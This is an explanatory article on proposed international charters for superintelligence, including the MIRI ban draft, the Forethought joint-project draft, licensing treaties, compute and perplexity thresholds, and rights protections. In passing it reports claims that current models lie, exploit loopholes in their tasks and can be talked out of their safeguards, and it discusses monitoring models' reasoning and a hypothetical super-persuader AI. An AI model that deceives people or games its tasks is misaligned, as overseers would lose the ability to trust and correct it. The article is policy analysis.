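# Proposed international charters for governing superintelligence: rights, anti-monopoly rules and enforcement clauses

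## What an international charter for superintelligence is

An international charter for superintelligence would be a founding treaty that sets out rights, duties and institutions for artificial intelligence that outperforms people, and that binds every state that ratifies it. No such charter is in force. Research groups and private authors have drafted several, and company heads and campaigners have made other proposals. The word "charter" can be confusing because companies also publish "charters", and AI developers write "constitutions" for their models.

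### Superintelligence and AGI

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, with early versions quickly building better ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before superintelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual or economic work humans do. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

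A treaty needs tighter definitions than these, because somebody has to decide whether a given machine falls under it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plain-English treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system that beat people at two-thirds of paid work would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but fall well short of Forethought's. The definition matters legally because the Forethought draft is an interim arrangement that must give way to a permanent one within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Under the draft, an expert committee decides when AGI has been reached.

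The most developed legal definition of superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is narrower than the everyday sense, because it excludes a machine that outdid every scientist alive but could not carry out such a plan. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets the definition, so under the draft anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Those limits are amounts of computation, which an inspector can estimate, so in practice legal decisions would depend much more on them than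 on the definition.

### Why write the rules first

The main argument for early rules is that a mistake might be impossible to undo. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything. They add that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. If a dangerous model already exists, a treaty has to control every use of it as well as the training of new models, which is far more invasive than controlling training alone. AI that does AI research could also shorten the last stage of development to months or a few years.

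Bostrom and colleagues note that well-considered norms and institutions typically take years or decades to conceive and put in place. They suggest that bargaining might be easier early on because, while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, most parties should want a kind of insurance in which the winner shares some of the gains. Once a likely winner emerges, it has less reason to sign. This uncertainty, or "veil of ignorance", has shrunk since they wrote, however. MIRI's summary of its draft starts from the premise that the United States and China lead everyone else by a substantial margin.

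There is a reasonable case for waiting. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2025) cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and hard to control by the time they know enough. Rules written before people understand a technology can also lock in mistakes, which is why Forethought wants its project to avoid locking in major decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought prohibition was unrealistic because stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime". They still wanted an international inspectorate, and said of existential risk that "we can't just be reactive". Collingridge's dilemma seems to be a stronger argument against fixing the content of the rules early than against deciding early who will make them and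 how.

### Treaties, declarations, company charters and AI constitutions

A treaty is an agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. A political declaration may look much the same, with a preamble, numbered commitments and a signing ceremony, but the states that sign it do not intend to be legally bound. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the risks of advanced AI. A government that ignores a declaration damages its reputation and perhaps loses some trust, but it does not break the law.

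A company charter binds, at most, the company that wrote it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, gives no outsider the power to enforce its commitments. In it, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI suggests that this could apply when the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

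Later events show how weakly such a document binds the company that wrote it. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported this as a rewriting of the company's principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the old mission and nowhere withdraws the charter, so other accounts that treated the charter as replaced went too far. But the new text omits the promise to stop and assist a rival. The closest it comes is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further. By June, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) was naming the five principles as the guide to its work. Altman promised to be open about when and why the principles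 change, but no one else has to agree to the changes.

Other documents are addressed to the AI itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. These documents work through training, to the extent they work. They give citizens no claims and impose no duties on states, and developers can revise them at will. A charter might one day require every developer to have one, much as aviation law requires airlines to keep operating manuals.

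### How a treaty comes to bind

States usually join a treaty in two steps. By signing, a government accepts the text and signals that it will consider joining. Until it decides, it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the formal consent that makes the state a party, once enough others have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. In the United States, the president can ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present approve. Decades can pass between the two steps. A superintelligence charter would mean little without China and the United States, and each has signed but not ratified one of the United Nations' two main human rights covenants. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights, as Bostrom and colleagues point out in a footnote.

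A state can also join with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter a clause for that state alone. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, prohibits reservations that contradict a treaty's object and purpose. A government that ratified a ban on superintelligence but exempted its own military laboratories would surely break this rule. Smaller exemptions are harder to judge, and negotiators can avoid disputes over them by forbidding reservations altogether, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles.

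The last step is to put the treaty into domestic law. In Britain, a ratified treaty has no effect in the courts until Parliament passes a law to implement it, though Britain cannot use its own law to excuse a breach to the other parties. A treaty of this sort binds companies only through domestic law. Under the first article of the MIRI draft, each state "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. A laboratory that trained a forbidden model would break its own country's law, and the country would break the treaty if it let the laboratory continue. If the laboratory moved to a state outside the treaty, neither that law nor the treaty would apply. The Forethought draft is unusual in letting very large companies buy membership, though only countries can vote.

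How well this works depends on whether states can still control their companies, which Chesterman doubts. Industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. He compares the standing of today's technology giants to that of the East India Company, which once had its own army. He also cites a United Nations review of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that the seven rich democracies of the G7 were party to all of them while more than a hundred states were party to none.

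### The questions a charter must answer

An early checklist comes from a paper that Bostrom and colleagues first circulated in 2016. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's priorities, whatever those are now, without trying to say which political values are right. If someone today gives economic equality a weight of X, and the special circumstances are Y, they looked for a simple rule, f<sub>Y</sub>(X), that gives the new weight. Where the rule shifts most starting weights in the same direction, it yields a "desideratum", a feature that people of many persuasions should want more of. They found twelve, which the right-hand column below restates as questions for a charter.

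| Heading | Desiderata | What a charter would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization; non-turbulence | Whether to build superintelligence, how fast and under what safety rules; who may step in if coordination fails |
| Allocation | Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity; continuity | What everyone receives; what keeps wealth and power from piling up in a few hands |
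| Population | Mind crime prevention; population policy | Whether digital minds have protections; who may create them, and how many |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability | Who decides, how quickly, and how the rules change |

The argument for universal benefit is that even a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger, so in fairness she should get a share of the gains. Epsilon-magnanimity is the idea that a tiny fraction of vast resources can satisfy a great many needs, so the important guarantee is that this fraction is never zero. The paper's example is a yearly income of $40,000 for everyone alive, which would cost about $300 trillion for 7.6 billion people. That would be 5% of world output if output grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which takes roughly six doublings. "Mind crime" means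 mistreating digital minds that can feel.

Some items on the list conflict. Conditional stabilization could require intensive global surveillance, which would conflict with privacy, or strict suppression of dangerous scientific knowledge, which would conflict with open access to discoveries. Speed and decisiveness are hard to get from a treaty. The paper calls for governance that can act on "timescales much shorter" than treaty-making allows, or for a way to slow AI down to match. It also warns of a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Because treaty law rests on the consent of states, a charter negotiated after such a system existed would be suspect from the start.

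The list, which is presented as incomplete, leaves out inspection and penalties. Individual rights appear only in passing, as one way to leave people with some control over their own lives. A full charter would need to cover inspection, penalties and individual rights, and to settle who may own what the machines discover.

### The drafts, from 1946 to 2026

The forerunner is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, license the rest and inspect everywhere. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. It abstained when the commission voted that December, and the plan failed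 in the Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, was less ambitious and now has 191 parties. The veto, a point of dispute in 1946, also appears in the MIRI draft, which gives one each to the United States and China.

The main texts since then on AI are these:

- United Nations University's *A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution* is a call by three outside contributors for a charter to found a global AI institution, with no drafted articles.
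- OpenAI's 2023 paper proposed an inspectorate for the largest AI efforts, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- A public statement of late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a sample treaty against superintelligence whose authors say they are not well versed in international law.
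- The MIRI draft (November 2025) has fifteen articles that would halt the advance towards superintelligence; MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is the short way in.
- The Forethought draft (January 2026) would instead have a group of countries build AGI together, on the model of Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite network.
- Super Duper Space Force's *Artificial Intelligence Accords* (2026) is a self-published model instrument of thirty articles on AI in general.
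- Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged international lawyers to start work on regulating AI.
- Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued for a ban before another "warning shot".
- Altman asked the Security Council for global standards in September 2026, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.
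- Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls that world leaders made at the UN that month and asked for practical solutions to follow.
- OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

No draft backed by an institution combines individual rights, rules against monopoly, public-domain access to knowledge and enforcement. MIRI's draft has strong enforcement and protects whistleblowers, but it is an arms-control text with no bill of rights. Forethought's draft shares out benefits but would deliberately create a monopoly on AGI, on the theory that a supervised monopoly is safer than a race.

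The *Accords* come closest. They give people a right to an explanation, human review and appeal when AI shapes a serious decision about them. They oppose leaving general-purpose AI, essential computing power or public knowledge in the hands of a few unaccountable companies or governments, and they list penalties up to criminal liability. However, the monopoly clause uses "should" where many of the rights use "shall", and no article puts discoveries in the public domain. The *Accords* leave penalties to national authorities, with an international body that can review, report and advise. They do not define superintelligence. The sponsors, a group called the Super Duper Space Force and a few online collaborators, describe the text as a proposal that "is not law", and no state has adopted it.

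It may be unrealistic to expect one document to do all this. Scher and colleagues expect the parts of their draft to end up in different agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons, where the inspection agency, the non-proliferation treaty and the arms-reduction treaties came separately over about thirty-five years.

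## What the charter would forbid, license or build

The first operative clause of a charter sets out what anyone may build, and the other clauses depend on it. Inspectors need it to identify breaches, and rules for sharing a machine's benefits apply only if the charter allows that machine to be built. Drafters have proposed three designs: a ban on superintelligence and on the training that leads towards it, a single project owned by many states, and a licence for developers who pass audits.

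### Prohibition

Article I of the MIRI draft commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, parties must also refrain from activities that "materially advance" towards it. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger commitment than the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers promise only not to hand over their weapons or help others to get them. The nuclear treaty survived when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb, but a treaty against superintelligence fails the first time anyone builds it, whether or not they have joined. Parties must therefore assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in non-member states.

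A phrase like "materially advance" is unenforceable without numbers. Articles II and IV supply them, counted in FLOP, the total arithmetic operations used in training:

- Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking or telling the treaty's officials.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer needs approval beforehand and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is illegal.
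- Post-training is illegal above 10<sup>23</sup>. The term normally means the later training that adapts a model once its initial training is over, but the draft extends it to any further training of models that existed before the agreement.

The lower limit on post-training could stop people from greatly improving models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had released the weights of many of them, so no treaty could recall the released ones.

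To get a training run in the middle band approved, a developer must give the treaty's technical agency supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each consent in writing after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The agency can then ask for copies of the model as training proceeds, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The middle band starts at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit, can perform in about a week. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model on such a cluster for a month would first need American and Chinese inspectors to come and approve it.

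The agency may grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. Exemptions can go above 10<sup>24</sup> unless the United States or China vetoes them.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which predates the MIRI draft, also sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with regulation starting at 10<sup>21</sup>. It prohibits possessing and using systems above that limit as well as developing them, so if applied literally today, it would require states to switch off the 50 to 100 models that the MIRI draft leaves running. It also bans human-level AI, whatever the amount of computation. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and an international agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency could build such systems safely. *The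 Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills for national bans in the United States and Britain.

### A joint project

The Forethought draft would create an organisation called Intelsat for AGI to build AGI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and it defines each term. Safe models have been tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans such as making new bioweapons. Secure models are ones that even a state's hackers could not steal and nobody could realistically make unsafe. Beneficial AGI improves people's reasoning and cooperation, protects individual rights and helps people live longer and better lives. The definition of "secure" is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which lets members vote to release a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model,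 so a capable model could hardly stay secure after a release.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy in later. The organisation would hire one or more companies to do the work and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Eventually it would build superintelligence. Members would need its approval to train their own models above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and oversight to verify that the models were not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. Non-members who wanted to stay in good standing would need approval above the same threshold.

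The project would respond to a dangerous race with larger training runs. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks control over the pace is worth it. A developer with a long lead can stop for a few months at a critical moment without a rival overtaking it. The lead would be expensive, since the largest training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

Forethought holds this view tentatively and sets out the drawbacks. A joint project would constrain any single country more than a purely American government project would, but it would be more bureaucratic and secrets could leak from more places. Private development under regulation would be less centralised and perhaps more innovative. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks it less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The membership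 looks like the biggest weakness to members and outsiders alike, because if China stayed out, the project would have a well-equipped rival and the race it was supposed to end would continue.

### Licensing

A licensing treaty would let development continue unless an authority stops it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one version, called a conditional AI safety treaty. Any developer above a compute threshold would undergo audits of the model, the security of its weights and other secrets, and how the company makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the proposal, would like the treaty to cover public and private projects, including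 military ones, and considers American and Chinese membership essential.

The design depends on the quality of the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues say have limits. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's results, and no one can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's institute has acknowledged that it cannot currently use its evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

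A licensing treaty would also have to settle who must prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. A model that can answer biology questions, for instance, may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would therefore run trials that could convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised experiment on whether amateurs with AI could make a bioweapon. Miotti and a co-author, Akash Wasil, would instead require the developer to produce positive evidence of safety. With today's tests, institutes that had to prove danger would rarely be able to pause anything, while requiring developers to prove safety would come close to a ban.

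Drafters can also combine the designs. A proposed treaty by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues include in their review, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from going beyond 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

The MIRI draft stops all ordinary training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Forethought draft does not ask for approval until 10<sup>27</sup>. The table places them among other laws and proposals:

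| Training compute (FLOP) | What begins there |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Regulation under Miotti's 2023 treaty |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Approval and monitoring in the MIRI draft |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | MIRI's ban on post-training; Bilge's joint laboratory |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | The general ban in both the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | "Systemic risk" duties in the European Union's AI Act |
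| 10<sup>26</sup> | Reporting under a 2023 US executive order, since revoked |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Approval by the joint project in the Forethought draft |

Sixteen H100s running flat out would need about two years to reach MIRI's ban and about two thousand to reach Forethought's line.

The thresholds differ because they serve different purposes. Forethought's is meant to keep outsiders from overtaking the project, so it can leave most commercial AI unrestricted. MIRI's has to keep everyone, including the parties, well below the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows where that point is. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's threshold slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025. They chose a level at which they did not expect models to be dangerous, and left a margin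 for better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the thousandfold margin would last a little over six years (3<sup>6.3</sup> ≈ 1,000), after which a run at MIRI's limit would produce roughly what a run at Forethought's limit produces now. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Both drafts allow the thresholds to change, and the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

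Compute has become the usual measure because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance. Scholefield and colleagues found most alternatives harder to apply, because algorithms are hard to quantify and there is no standard way to score the quality of training data. However, the link between compute and ability is an empirical pattern and may not last.

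The draft treaties leave gaps in how they count training operations. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a developer who trained with shorter, less precise numbers could argue that it had performed hardly any. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. But its definitions do not settle whether several rounds of post-training on the same model add up. Ten rounds of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each would total nine times the limit. Inspectors would see every round, since each falls in the monitored band, but they would need a rule that counts the rounds together before they could refuse one for exceeding the limit.

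### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Altman and Brockman argue that even if alignment succeeds, something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

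OpenAI's proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI can get is unfinished as a charter clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it doesn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. The proposal does tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

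The measure that OpenAI favours is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its "surprisal" is −log p. That is zero if the model was certain and right, and large if it had thought the token unlikely. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, developers train a model by pushing down its average surprisal, or cross-entropy. Perplexity is the same average with the logarithm undone. Over a text of T tokens,

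perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub>) ),

where p(x<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the model gave to token number t after reading the tokens before it. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-two chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the technical case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that progress in prediction is the main source of new abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common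 limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute in that it reflects better algorithms. But it only measures pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a Don't Worry About the Vase blog post that welcomes OpenAI's openness, raises this as a central objection. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and scored about the same, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from post-training and from models that reason at length.

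In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models could still improve under a cap on perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on a broad index of capabilities from its perplexity and release date. With perplexity held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

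Developers could also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Even without cheating, perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would bring its models closer to any fixed limit. Negotiators could correct for this, as Ivanov did in his study, but they would have to write the correction into the rule.

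### Three hard cases

The definitions classify unusual systems differently. MIRI's depends on whether a system has the power to destroy humanity, and Forethought's on whether it can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. That work includes nursing and plumbing, so a machine that reasoned better than every scientist might not meet Forethought's definition if it lacked a cheap robot body.

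A system that did only mathematics, but did it better than any mathematician, would be neither superintelligence under the MIRI draft nor AGI under the Forethought draft, so both drafts would regulate it by the size of its training run. Under the MIRI draft, a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need an exemption, which either the United States or China could refuse on the ground that better mathematics also helps AI research. Miotti's treaty provides no exemptions. Under the Forethought draft, the developer could train freely up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and would then face the question of whether the system could automate AI research. Auditors under a licensing treaty would probably find this the easiest case, because they could test a narrow system for dangerous skills and find few. A perplexity limit might not cover it, since a model trained only on proofs would be bad at predicting ordinary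 prose. Such narrow systems may also be rare. The model that Pachocki associates with groundbreaking mathematics was a general language model, and a government that wanted similar results would be asking to exempt the kind of system the MIRI draft is meant to stop.

A small but efficient model is harder for the draft to cover. With a much better algorithm, a developer might use just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train a model as capable as one that needs 10<sup>24</sup> today. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, this would be possible in a little over four years. Article IV of the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report the training run. The presumption that unauthorised developers are aiming at superintelligence would not apply either, because the developer would have broken no limit. Officials could lower the threshold, but only once they knew about the advance.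 A developer might also use a large existing model to write the training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the draft would count the compute used to generate that data as part of the training run.

Under the Forethought draft, an outsider who built AGI with less than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not have broken the compute rule, but would apparently have started the five-year countdown to a permanent treaty, which begins when anyone develops AGI. A licensing treaty with a compute threshold would also miss a model trained with less compute than the threshold. Perplexity works better here because a model that predicts text well has low perplexity, however little compute was used to train it.

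The hardest case is a team of agents. An operator takes a permitted model, runs ten thousand copies and gives each a role in a shared task. The operator has trained nothing new, so no training threshold applies. The copies have the same perplexity as a single model, however long they reason. The MIRI draft defines AI as a "computational system", which could describe the whole team. Article I would then forbid a team that could destroy humanity, but enforcers could not safely test whether a team met that definition. Scher and colleagues say their framework concentrates on preventing training. Forethought's draft includes a "collection of systems" in its definition of AGI, but its members' duties still depend on training compute. An auditor could test a model in teams before licensing it, but a customer, rather than the audited developer, may later assemble the team. To cover such teams properly,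 a charter would need rules on how much computation anyone may use to run models, and for what. Neither the MIRI draft nor the Forethought draft sets a figure for that computation.

### The case for a long halt

Scher and colleagues argue for stopping partly because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They compare this with the nuclear industry, where governments insist on strict precautions against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Delay also harms people, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

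The next premise is that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still persuade leading models to ignore their safeguards, and models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Amodei believes superintelligence can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The failures of current models make it hard to see how anyone could issue a licence on the basis of demonstrated safety today, though they do not prove that superintelligence will be uncontrollable. The British institute's admission about its own tests supports MIRI on the licensing point.

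Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough on their own, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, favour the attacker, and even good defences may arrive too late. The Existential Risk Observatory is more hopeful that aligned AI could help defend against unaligned AI, but it concedes that little research has tested whether the defence would win.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because leaders could always end the treaty early. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might ask for a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. The MIRI halt could therefore end in something like the Forethought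 project.

Having AI do the alignment research could shorten a pause. Scher and colleagues respond that early AGI may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that its developers would need justified confidence either that it was aligned or that they could get useful work from it anyway. Forethought accepts much shorter pauses, provided one project has a large enough lead to take them at the right moments.

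Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. His proposed legislation would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and would limit the speed at which AI improves AI. For now, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei notes that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses for a fuller rule. Reece thought even two weeks would help prevent a runaway loop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85.

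The last premise is that a halt has to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years. Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a strong objection to an American pause but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which would bind China on the same terms, so the dispute depends on whether each side could detect the other's cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

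They also admit that an authoritarian government could use the means of enforcing it, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. Forethought shares this fear but proposes to continue building superintelligence, with control divided among several governments.

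## Protections for individuals

All three designs give somebody new power over ordinary people. Inspectors enforcing a ban would know where the chips are and what AI researchers are working on. A joint project would give governments control of superintelligence, and licensing would leave that control with companies. A chapter on individual rights would have to protect people from inspectors, governments and companies, and from AI systems that cause harm on their own.

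### Whom the rights would bind

Human rights treaties, like other treaties, bind companies only through domestic law. The main one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges governments to respect people's rights and protect them from abuse by others, including companies. A charter could go further and require each state to impose specific duties on every developer within its borders.

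An AI system has no legal duties of its own. If an autonomous agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim would have to sue its developer or operator, and each could blame the other, so a charter would need to specify in advance who must compensate the victim.

A less obvious gap in protection is that international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. A treaty inspectorate or a joint project would probably ask for similar immunity, so people would need another way to bring complaints against it.

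### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, is the closest thing to a rights chapter in existing AI law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. The convention covers activities at any stage in the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include superintelligence, though the text does not mention it.

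Governments must apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to their own AI and to contractors acting for them. For other private companies, they must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

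The convention exempts much of what a superintelligence charter would govern. It excludes national defence entirely. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law. It also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A laboratory that did not release its most powerful model could therefore argue that the convention did not apply, at least until the model affected somebody outside the laboratory.

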